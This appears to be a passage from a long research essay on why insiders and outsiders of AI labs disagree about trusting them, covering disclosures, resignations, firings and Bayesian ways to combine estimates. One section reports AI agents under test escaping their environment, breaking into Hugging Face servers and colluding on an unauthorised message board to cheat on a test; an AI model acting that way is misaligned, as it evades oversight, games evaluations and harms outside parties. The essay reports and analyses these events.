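Barnes still thought the remaining jobs were worth doing. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, good security staff could stop others from stealing its models, and safety researchers might do important work there even with little political power. He also said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer.

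Raemon thought the case for security jobs was reasonable but weakly disagreed with it. He objected mainly to jobs that OpenAI described as alignment research. The company had broken its compute promise to its own alignment team, so he saw no reason to believe its job advertisements. He guessed, with 60% confidence, that one advertised alignment job was closer to making models more capable.

Barnes doubted that the descriptions of OpenAI's safety teams were "straightforward lies", although he thought the teams might get limited resources. He said he would reconsider listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI changed its stated goal to one less related to safety. Both men knew about the broken promise but disagreed about how much it should lower confidence in the company's other statements.

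Other participants thought the listing itself was the problem. Elizabeth, a forum user, argued that anyone who needed a job board to tell them about OpenAI was unlikely to make a difference there. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, suggested separating employers that 80,000 Hours endorsed from those where a job might merely be useful. Oliver Habryka wanted 80,000 Hours to compare OpenAI to a tobacco company, and to act more like a rating agency willing to publish bad ratings. He pointed out that people had trusted the effective altruism community's good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

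Barnes changed the wording of the disclaimers on 5 July. On 24 July another forum user, Linda Linsefors, said she could not find one.

Raemon had believed since 2023 that OpenAI's culture was beyond repair, but private conversations would have given him little to cite. In the July post, he said he had focused on points that were easy to argue in public, such as the compute promise, the exit agreements and Toner's account of the board. Public information was therefore useful even to someone who had already lost most of his trust, because he could use it to show others why they should lose theirs. He published the post without first showing it to 80,000 Hours because he had found private discussion of such matters "more paralyzing than helpful".

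### Which parts were news, and to whom

| What came out in May 2024 | Who had expected or heard it | To whom it was news |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI put products ahead of long-term safety | Ruthenis and Leahy from public evidence; Raemon from staff | People who had taken Superalignment as a sign of seriousness |
| Superalignment did not get its promised compute | Breitman had guessed at a shortage; one LessWrong reader had noticed hints in the press | Linch, and probably most others who had believed the pledge |
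| Departing staff had promised not to criticise OpenAI | Gloor thought it likely; Gwern had probably heard | Many people who had taken former employees' silence at face value |
| OpenAI had threatened their vested equity and made them keep the terms secret | Former staff and perhaps a few of their friends | Nearly everyone else, including Raemon, Chintala and Ó hÉigeartaigh |

Outsiders could infer OpenAI's priorities from its launches, its hiring and the outcome of the board crisis, so people who watched it closely had often lost some trust before Leike wrote anything. Almost nothing public pointed to the threat against equity. The strongest hint was Kokotajlo's statement that he had given up his own, made only weeks before Piper's report. This is probably why the contract surprised so many people, whether or not they already thought OpenAI was reckless.

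## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Disclosed fact | Who knew | From when | Public | Lag in months | News to connected outsiders? | News to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers threatened vested equity | Managers, and leavers who read the papers | 2019 | May 2024 | About 60 | To most | Yes |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board | Directors | November 2022 | May 2024 | 18 | No record | Yes |
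| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Some staff, later the directors | Late 2022 | June 2024 | About 18 | No record | Yes |
| A hacker copied OpenAI's internal discussions | All staff | April 2023 | July 2024 | 15 | Partly | Yes |
| Managers refused Superalignment's requests for compute | The team and senior managers | July to November 2023 | May 2024 | 6–10 | Partly | Yes |
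| Altman's statement about legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, then Sutskever and the independent directors | 2023 | March 2025 | At least 16 | No record | Partly |
| Sutskever's memo | Sutskever, the independent directors, probably Murati | Autumn 2023 | March 2025 | At least 16 | No record | Partly |
| Anthropic used secret non-disparagement terms | Managers, and staff who received them | Unknown | Mid-2024 | Unknown | Not to Habryka | Yes |
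| Safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o | Safety staff | May 2024 | July 2024 | 2 | No record | Partly |
| Anthropic was drafting a policy without its old promise to pause | Anthropic staff | By January 2025 | February 2026 | About 13 | To some | To some |

The last two columns depend on what people happened to write when each fact came out. "No record" means nobody seems to have left evidence either way. "Partly" means there had been hints, such as the board's public complaint about Altman's candour.

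Nine of the ten facts have a rough starting date, and the median lag between that date and the fact becoming public is about 16 months. That probably understates how long such facts stay private, because the table can include only those that came out.

Seven of the ten cases became public between May and July 2024. Each disclosure probably made others more likely, since OpenAI released former staff from their agreements after Piper's first report, and people may find it easier to talk once others have done so. Facts that more people knew did not always come out sooner. All of OpenAI's staff could have told a reporter about the hacker, but the story took 15 months to come out. Far fewer people knew how rushed the GPT-4o tests were, but that became public after two months, when reporters were already asking about safety at the company.

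### Four causes of disagreement

If insiders and outsiders differ only because insiders learned something earlier, the gap should close once that information is published. The case of the refused compute comes closest to this pattern. Leike and Mowshowitz both started with some confidence in the company and lost much of it after learning of the refusals, but Leike learned of them months earlier.

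Learning that evidence was filtered also changes how much weight older evidence deserves. Once people knew about the exit agreements, years of silence from former staff became weaker evidence of good conduct. Insiders relied on filtered evidence too, such as the answer a director got about Labenz and the screenshots in Sutskever's memo.

People who start with different beliefs can still disagree after reading the same documents. Karnofsky and Habryka could both read every version of Anthropic's scaling policy, and LeCun did not dispute Leike's facts.

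An event in July 2026 reversed the usual order. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on a blog that has followed AI risk for years, found this reaction baffling. The blogger thought that anyone who had read the literature, as Altman had, should have regarded such an incident as "the most bog-standard possible expectation", and would have trusted Altman more if he had said so. Different expectations, rather than earlier access, can explain why the best-informed insider reported a shock while an outsider with no special access reported almost none.

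Many people had published the general prediction years before, so those who reacted calmly were not necessarily judging in hindsight. But the published predictions were about what AI systems would do, not whether OpenAI would take reasonable care to prevent it.

### How selection makes insiders look unanimous

Selection can produce disagreement even if nobody has secret information or changes their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom distrust its leaders. Over a year, 30% of the distrustful employees leave, compared with 10% of the others. A third of the distrustful leavers publicly explain why they left, but only a tenth of the contented leavers do.

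| Group | Distrustful | Content | Share distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at the start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Leavers who speak publicly | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Staff who remain | 210 | 630 | 25% |

An outsider who reads the public statements would think that insiders had overwhelmingly lost faith, while a new recruit who asks around the office would hear that three quarters of the staff are happy. If the lab hires nobody and people keep leaving at the same rates for two more years, only 17% of the remaining staff will be distrustful. The company could then report a steady recovery in morale even though no employee has changed their mind.

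If a contract stops people who leave from speaking out, the 30 critical statements disappear, and the public hears mainly from current employees who like their jobs. OpenAI was in roughly this position until May 2024. The sudden run of criticism from former employees that summer could therefore have appeared without any change in what the staff as a whole thought, and it mostly shows that some people had been holding back.

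Selection also links the two companies. The group that left OpenAI with Amodei at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic included people who distrusted OpenAI's leaders. Leike's move in 2024 took another such person from OpenAI to Anthropic. If the people who moved thought better of Anthropic than of OpenAI, each move would have raised average trust among employees at both companies, even if neither company had changed its conduct.

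Departures during one week in February 2026 show that people who leave AI labs differ in how much they say publicly. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times article about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she feared that OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left that week with friendly posts on X. Half of xAI's founders had now left, which might mean something about the company, but the two men's posts gave outsiders almost no information about it.

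Companies also select people by deciding whom to hire and dismiss, and reporters do so by looking for people who are worried. The proportion of critics among the people outsiders hear from is therefore a bad estimate of the proportion inside the companies, though this doesn't make any particular critic wrong.

### Speaking up in 2026

Staff at the leading labs said much more in public in 2026 than they had two years earlier, many while still employed there. On 28 July, two weeks after the break-in, employees of several companies published a petition called Pacing the Frontier, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Willison gives the number of signers as 1,324, of whom 394 worked at OpenAI. Only 11 current and former OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024.

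The two numbers measure different things, because the 2024 letter criticised the signers' own employers and the petition blamed no company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that the petition's signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Fortune (2026) also lists Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and senior scientists from Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic endorsed the petition, and OpenAI's corporate account appeared to do the same. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with the company's leaders, so the signature, like those on the 2023 staff letter, is weak evidence of what the employee thought of them.

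The petition is better evidence that many staff were worried about the speed of AI development. It may also have made that worry safer to express. Astral Codex Ten argued that everyone at these companies now knew that executives approved of supporting a slowdown.

METR's investigation of the break-in followed in late August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrated on the week of 7–13 July. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored.

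OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. But the agreement excluded the questions that bear most directly on OpenAI's conduct: how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and how good its own investigation was.

This evidence was filtered, but the investigators listed what they had not examined and stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore avoid taking the lack of criticism of OpenAI's safeguards as a good sign. Nobody could make a similar allowance for the exit agreements before 2024, because the agreements were secret.

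The break-in also contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Coxon had once worked at OpenAI but learned of the break-in as an outsider to the company. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and reports that a senior colleague still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Within a month, Coxon was due to testify to New York's city council, whose speaker had invited AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

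### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and gave his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so outsiders had been relying on documents he helped produce. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and he blamed its culture more than any missing rule. He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants have.

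Robinson criticized OpenAI's method of releasing systems, finding problems and then fixing them. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the systems' capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", and he did not accuse them of bad faith. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

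Anyone who believed Leike in May 2024 that OpenAI put launches before safety had already accounted for part of Robinson's essay. But Robinson had watched many launches after Leike left, so his account is also new evidence that the problem continued, or at least that another well-placed employee thought it did.

凤凰网科技 quotes less impressed readers online who wanted anyone resigning on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they owned and had sold. Those figures would give some evidence of selection in who resigns publicly, though they would not show whether Robinson was right. An employee who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign and write an essay, while a newer colleague who shares that opinion but has a mortgage may keep quiet.

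### The October firings

Two days before Robinson's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and coined the term "pacing", which the petition used.

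On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that remaining staff were now afraid to speak. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

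Each described a different reason for being dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied, "Talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive message in an executive's email account, which she could still see because IT had not removed her access, and had reported it within minutes.

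OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not disclose what specifically they had done. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader said OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

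Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he thought it crucial to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. The case resembles Aschenbrenner's 2024 dismissal over an alleged leak, but this time outsiders heard the researchers' side after a week instead of almost two months.

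### Has the lag shortened?

Most of the dates from 2026 suggest that the delay between insiders learning something and the public hearing about it has shortened. OpenAI disclosed the break-in during the month it happened, and outside investigators had published a report by the end of the following month. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and OpenAI described this publicly in August. That is a delay of about three months if staff noticed at once, but it isn't clear when they noticed. Robinson and Coxon explained themselves as they left, whereas Saunders had taken seven months to tell the Senate what he knew.

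This comparison is too favourable to 2026. The break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, Hugging Face, which had every reason to investigate and talk about it, while a refused request for compute has no such victim. To learn whether OpenAI has become more open, one would need to compare similar facts from both periods, such as internal disputes, but those of 2026 may not have come out yet.

The other difficulty is that only short lags can be observed for recent facts. In December 2026 nobody outside the labs can know of a 2026 fact that will stay secret for two years. Similarly, by December 2023 insiders already knew at least seven of the facts in the table at the start of this section, and none of them was public. An average lag calculated then would have included only the quick disclosures.

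The firings could make future lags longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people know a fact and each has a 1% chance of making it public in any month. The chance that at least one does so in a given month is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and the average wait is five and a half months. If the firings halve each person's chance of speaking, the average wait rises to ten and a half months. If only four people know the fact, the average wait is about 25 months even at the original 1% chance. Real employees don't decide independently, as the rush of disclosures in 2024 shows, so fear of speaking might spread through a company as quickly as willingness to speak did that year.

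This effect doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's accusations were true, because staff who don't know what the three researchers did can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves. The dismissals also removed two of the people who had worked with METR, though OpenAI says it is still committed to letting outside evaluators in. If those evaluators get continuing access and are free to publish, they could shorten the lag without any employee taking a risk.

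People at OpenAI and Anthropic were still voicing concerns seven weeks later. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models were hard or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others to stop training new ones. Several feared executives would put profits first.

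OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Much of this concerned the difficulty of controlling AI, which leaders at both companies had already discussed openly. The accounts of the internal tests and the debate over releases were more clearly new. But Mills's sources were anonymous, which makes their fears much harder to follow up than a signed complaint like Leike's, and two dozen worried people may or may not represent thousands of employees. After the firings, staff may keep talking as quickly as before but reveal less that others can check.

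### Those who stayed

Most of OpenAI's employees did not leave over any of this, which is hard to explain if the difference was simply that insiders knew more than outsiders. Very few insiders knew some of the most important facts. About five people, fewer than 1% of the staff, had seen Sutskever's memo when the board dismissed Altman. Superalignment had around 25 members when it closed, equivalent to about 3% of the November 2023 workforce. The theft of internal discussions is the only event in the table that all staff could have known about from the start, and it doesn't seem to have caused a wave of resignations.

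Some people knew a damaging fact but stayed. According to Sutskever, Altman told Pachocki one of his conflicting stories about how the company would be run. Pachocki became chief scientist and still held that position when he signed the petition in 2026. Sutskever considered this a lie, but Pachocki may have considered it a misunderstanding, or thought he could do more good by staying. Kokotajlo's friends who kept working on AGI safety at OpenAI had presumably heard his reasons for leaving but were not persuaded to go.

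Staff turnover makes "insiders" an even looser description. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Most of his colleagues in 2026 had therefore joined after the ChatGPT launch and the test in India. If they knew what the directors had or hadn't been told about either, many had probably read it in the news.

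## How to combine insiders' and outsiders' judgements

Someone deciding whether to join a lab, fund its critics or regulate it may need to combine several insiders' and outsiders' estimates into a single figure. Averaging them can count one piece of evidence several times, because some of the people may have heard about an episode from the same colleague or read the same newspaper article.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the problem with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two people each see it land heads once. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so each person's odds that the coin is two-headed go from 1 to 2, which is a probability of 2/3. The right joint answer is also 2/3 if they watched the same toss. If they watched different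 tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 and the right answer is 4/5. An average gives 2/3 either way, and someone who sees only the two estimates can't tell which answer is correct.

Sutskever relied on Murati for much of his memo, so an OpenAI director who heard the same complaint from both of them sometimes had only one independent piece of evidence. On the legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo, their two accounts deserved little more weight than Murati's alone. But Sutskever heard directly what Altman told him and Pachocki, so his account of that was independent evidence. The directors therefore had to weigh each claim in the memo separately.

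People's evidence often overlaps only in part. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much to discount it. The paper measures evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because the logarithms of independent pieces of evidence add up. If t people have equally good evidence and any two of them share a proportion ρ of it, each person's evidence gets a weight of 1/(1 + (t − 1)ρ). With no overlap, the weight is 1. If ρ is 0.5, ten people get a weight of 0.18 each and together count as 1.8 independent witnesses, and adding more people with the same overlap never brings the total to two.

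### Why honest people should end up agreeing

In theory, insiders and outsiders could talk until they agreed, and nobody would need to combine their estimates. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same priors, meaning the probabilities they held before learning anything. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

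To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the insider's estimate is 30%. Then the insider's estimate would be 30% in every situation that the insider and outsider still jointly consider possible, so the event's probability across all those situations is 30%. The same reasoning applies to the outsider's estimate. Both estimates are the probability of the same event across the same situations, so they must be equal.

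Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely cases. Suppose a lab is trustworthy in cases 1 and 4 but not in cases 2 and 3. An insider can tell whether the true case is one of the first two or one of the last two, while an outsider can tell only whether it is case 4. If it is case 1, the insider is left with cases 1 and 2 and puts the probability that the lab is trustworthy at 1/2. The outsider is left with cases 1, 2 and 3 and puts it at 1/3. Both keep their estimates after hearing the other's.

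Now suppose the insider repeats 1/2. If the truth had been case 3, the insider would have started out unable to tell case 3 from case 4, ruled out case 4 on hearing the outsider say 1/3, and concluded that the lab was untrustworthy. Because the insider still says 1/2, the outsider can rule out case 3 and also move to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two people have the same priors and could have observed only a finite number of different things. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), agreement takes fewer steps than the number of things one person might have observed plus the number the other might have. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed examples in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for as many rounds as one likes and then suddenly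 agree.

People can also agree too early. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes two people who each privately toss a fair coin and then estimate the probability that the results differ. Both say 50% and agree at once, although they would know the answer if they compared results.

Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. Murati knew what Altman had told her about the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, and Jason Kwon, if the reporting is right, knew that he had given no such advice. Neither fact alone was a reason to distrust Altman, so they could have honestly told each other that their trust was unchanged. They had to compare the facts to see that Altman had apparently said something false.

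Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such failures are rare in their model, where people state exact probabilities and each can work out what the other must have seen. Someone who says "about 20%" reveals much less. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that people who reach agreement have used everyone's evidence if the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is known, as separate tosses of a coin are once its bias is known.

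### Which assumptions fail at the labs

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Complexity of Agreement* that much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem has focused on its assumption of common priors. People started with different levels of trust in the labs, as Yudkowsky and Hubinger did in Anthropic's scaling policy. The economist John Harsanyi argued that such differences should always come from different information. Aumann thought the theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. But he added that they might suspect each other of systematic errors, which would also explain the disagreement.

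The theorem also requires people to trust what others tell them. An outsider who didn't know about Sutskever's memo and took his warm farewell to OpenAI as his honest opinion of the company could have updated in the wrong direction.

Insiders must also be free to speak. Before May 2024, many former OpenAI employees could not safely state a low opinion of the company. Ordinary confidentiality agreements let people state an estimate but not the evidence behind it. Aumann shows why the evidence matters with a coin whose bias is unknown, where every possible bias is equally likely at the start. After one toss that lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. After three heads in four tosses, it is also 2/3. A listener who hears only "2/3" cannot tell whether the speaker saw one toss or four, and so doesn't know how much to revise their own estimate. Repeated exchanges could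 eventually reveal this, but few insiders and outsiders have them.

*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) suggests treating a silent person as repeating their last opinion. That would have been a mistake with OpenAI's former staff, whose last public opinion was often the enthusiasm they had expressed on joining. The paper also proves that almost any finite exchange of opinions could come from two perfectly rational people, as long as neither claims to be certain. A long public argument between a lab's staff and its critics therefore does not by itself show that either side is unreasonable.

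### What averages leave out

If people cannot talk until they agree, someone else has to combine their estimates. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One sees only a scan and the other only a blood test, and each says there is a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Any average of the two gives 90%, but someone who saw both results should be more confident. How much more depends on the probability that the patient was healthy before the tests. If it was 80%, the odds were 4 to 1, and each result alone raised them to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If the tests are independent given the patient's health, together they raise the odds to 4 × 2.25² = 20.25 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

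Satopää shows that averaging estimates gives shared evidence the right weight and private evidence too little. Suppose two OpenAI employees both knew about the 2023 hack, but only one knew that managers were refusing Superalignment's requests for computing power, and only the other knew how rushed the GPT-4o tests were. The hack influences both estimates, so it has its full effect on their average, but the refusals and the rushed tests each influence only one estimate, so each has half the effect it should. Giving one employee's estimate more weight reduces the weight of what only the other knows, and giving both more weight counts the hack too heavily.

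The same applies to medians and to averages without the highest and lowest estimates. Satopää proved that, in practice, any rule that always gives an answer strictly between the highest and lowest estimates when people disagree must lose or distort some of their information, even if each person judged their own evidence correctly. An average works well when people are looking at much the same thing. In 1906, 787 visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox they could all see, and their average of 1,197 pounds was one pound too low.

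Satopää and colleagues propose a partial-information model as an alternative. It treats the evidence as a pool of many small pieces, some for and some against, of which each forecaster sees a part. The less these parts overlap, the further the combined estimate should move from the forecasters' average towards 0 or 1. The researchers tested a simple version on predictions about 123 world events by 44 of the best forecasters from a tournament run by a US intelligence agency. The model's Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the plain average and 0.152 for always stating how often such events had happened.

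The gain was modest even though the test was favourable, with 17 to 34 forecasts per event. The model estimates the overlap partly from how similar the forecasts are, and a handful of insiders who each give one figure provide too little data for that. The paper's advice for cases where someone knows roughly how much information people share is easier to use. It recommends averaging the estimates of people who work closely together, and making the combined estimate more extreme than the average when people have drawn on separate sources. Averaging therefore suits two members of the same safety team, while the more extreme estimate suits a researcher who saw requests refused and a director who received false information about safety approvals.

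### Taking out what everyone knows

Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, ask people for two estimates, one using everything they know and one using only what they think everyone knows. If everyone has the same public information, and leaving aside an adjustment for people's attitudes to risk, their method for a yes-or-no question becomes:

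joint odds = Q × (P₁/Q) × (P₂/Q) × …

Q is the odds based on public information alone, and each P is one person's odds based on everything they know. Dividing each P by Q leaves only what that person's private information adds, so the public information counts only once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone starts 60% confident in a lab, which is odds of 1.5. A published story with a likelihood ratio of 1/6 lowers everyone's odds to 0.25. An insider also has private evidence with a ratio of 1/2, which lowers their odds to 0.125, or 11% confidence. An outsider has different private evidence with a ratio of 2/3, which lowers their odds to 0.167, or 14% confidence.

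| Method | Joint confidence in the lab |
|---|---|
| Average the two estimates | 13% |
| Count the public story once and each private item once | 8% |
| Treat the two estimates as fully independent | 1% |

The correct answer is 8%, because 0.25 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.083. This is lower than both people's estimates, so no average of the two could produce it. But someone who counts the story twice ends up far too pessimistic.

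Chen and colleagues tested a more general version of the formula in five sessions with groups of nine to eleven Stanford students. The students had to work out which of ten possible states was true by drawing balls from an urn that held three balls for the true state and one for each of the others. They saw some draws in private and others in common. In three of the five sessions, combining the students' estimates without removing the public information gave a worse result than treating all ten states as equally likely. When the experimenters removed the public information, the combined estimate beat the best individual in every session and a small betting market in four.

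The method assumes that people can tell public information from private and that their private information is independent. Both assumptions are doubtful at a lab. Three colleagues may each know that managers refused a request for chips and regard this as private information because no newspaper has reported it. The formula would then count the refusal three times. People also forget where they learned things, especially once a story they knew from work has appeared in the press.

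### Asking people to guess each other's answers

In another group of methods, called pivoting, each person gives their own forecast and guesses the average forecast of everyone else. People with private evidence expect others to have been less influenced by it, so the gap between the mean forecast, f, and the mean guess, g, shows which way the private evidence points. The "minimal pivot" is 2f − g. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) recommends a larger correction, 3f − 2g.

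Suppose a large panel estimates the percentage of a safety team's requests for computing power that managers have refused. Public reports suggest 20%, but the true figure is 70%. Four fifths of the panel have private evidence that on average points to the true figure but deserves only as much weight as the public reports. Those members estimate 45% on average and the rest estimate 20%, so the panel's average estimate, f, is 40%. The members with private evidence guess on average that other panelists will say 30%, while the rest guess 20%, so the average guess, g, is 28%.

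The gap is 12 points. The minimal pivot adds it to f once and gives 52%, while the neutral pivot adds it twice and gives 64%. Someone who knew the make-up of the panel and the quality of its evidence would add the gap 2.5 times and get exactly 70%, but whoever runs such a panel rarely knows either. Rilling chose to add it twice because that is the largest multiple that can be expected to do at least as well as the simple average for any large panel that fits the model.

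Rilling tested the method on data from twelve experiments, in which people estimated calories, grocery prices and the bias of coins, predicted basketball results and answered general-knowledge questions. The neutral pivot was more accurate than the simple average in all twelve experiments and the most accurate of the seven methods in eight of them. In the calorie estimates, it reduced the typical error from 419 to 382.

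Those panels had at least 46 members, and the neutral pivot performed poorly when Rilling cut them to about five members. Six people told the journalist Jeremy Kahn about Superalignment's computing power, and in a panel of that size, one forecast 20 points too low moves the average by about 3 points but the neutral pivot by 10.

Self-selection is a worse problem, because a larger panel doesn't fix it. People who left a lab in anger may also expect others to judge it less harshly than they do. The formula would treat that gap as private evidence and push the estimate further toward their harsher judgement.

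Rilling's proof also assumes that each person's private evidence is different. In one of the coin experiments, all the better-informed people saw the same extra tosses, like insiders who heard from the same colleague. The neutral pivot's typical error in that experiment was 8.5 points, compared with 9.3 for the simple average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When outsiders catch up

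A disclosure makes it especially easy to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier invented example of a safety test that managers cut short, an insider who learned of it went from 60% confidence in the lab to 20%, and an outsider who read about it a year later did the same. A third person might think that the insider's doubts could have been personal, but that an independent outsider has now reached the same conclusion. If this person counts both changes of mind as evidence, they apply the likelihood ratio of 1/6 twice for the same event, and more times if they also count the reactions of other readers.

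| People who have fallen to 20% | If each counts as new evidence | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| The insider | 20% | 20% |
| The insider and one outsider | 4% | 20% |
| The insider and two outsiders | 0.7% | 20% |
| The insider and three outsiders | 0.1% | 20% |

The correct figure stays the same however many people have heard about the test, because managers cut short only one. In May 2024 Mowshowitz and many others lost trust in OpenAI within days of reading about the refused compute and the exit agreements. The fact that they agreed with Leike and Kokotajlo shows how widely the news had spread, but it adds little to the case against the company.

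The overlap is harder to see with outsiders who have contacts inside the labs. Raemon formed a critical view of OpenAI's culture in 2023, relying partly on what OpenAI staff had told him. When former employees voiced the same view in 2024, he could look like an outsider who had reached it independently.

An outsider's reaction can still help check an insider's judgement. The insider had to decide how much the cut-short test mattered, and someone with a grievance might exaggerate its importance. If outsiders with no grievance read the same account and lose just as much trust, their reaction supports the insider's view of how serious it was to cut the test short, but not the claim that this happened. A disclosure may also bring better evidence than insiders had. Some people had heard about OpenAI's exit terms from friends, but Piper's documents showed them the exact wording and which executives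 had signed.

### The case for discounting insiders

Insiders often have a personal interest in what others believe, for example because they own valuable shares or have a new job at a competitor. Some have a grievance, as did at least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. Insiders may also see only a small part of the company.

Possible bias is a reason to give testimony less weight, but rarely a reason to ignore it. Suppose a dismissed employee says that managers cut short a safety test. As before, this has a 10% chance of happening at a trustworthy lab and a 60% chance at an untrustworthy one. The employee would certainly report a real case, but would also make the accusation 30% of the time if it were false. An outsider would then hear the accusation with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37% if the lab is trustworthy and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 72% if it is not. The likelihood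 ratio is about 0.51, so the outsider's confidence that the lab is trustworthy falls from 60% to 44%. If a document later proves that managers did cut the test short, that confidence falls to 20%, whatever the employee's motives were.

The discount should also depend on whether a claim serves the speaker's interests. Kokotajlo's criticism of OpenAI and Drake Thomas's admission about Anthropic's safety commitments both went against the speaker's interests, so they need little discount. Aumann reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already believe. That could affect a contented employee with valuable shares at least as much as an angry former employee. Outsiders have interests too, as Musk's ownership of a rival company shows.

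If each insider sees only part of a company, that is a reason to consult more of them rather than ignore them. People who see different parts have less evidence in common, so each of them adds more. But someone on a neglected team may wrongly assume that the whole company works the same way, so it makes sense to trust what such people saw more than their overall verdict.

### What to ask, how to weigh it and when to write it down

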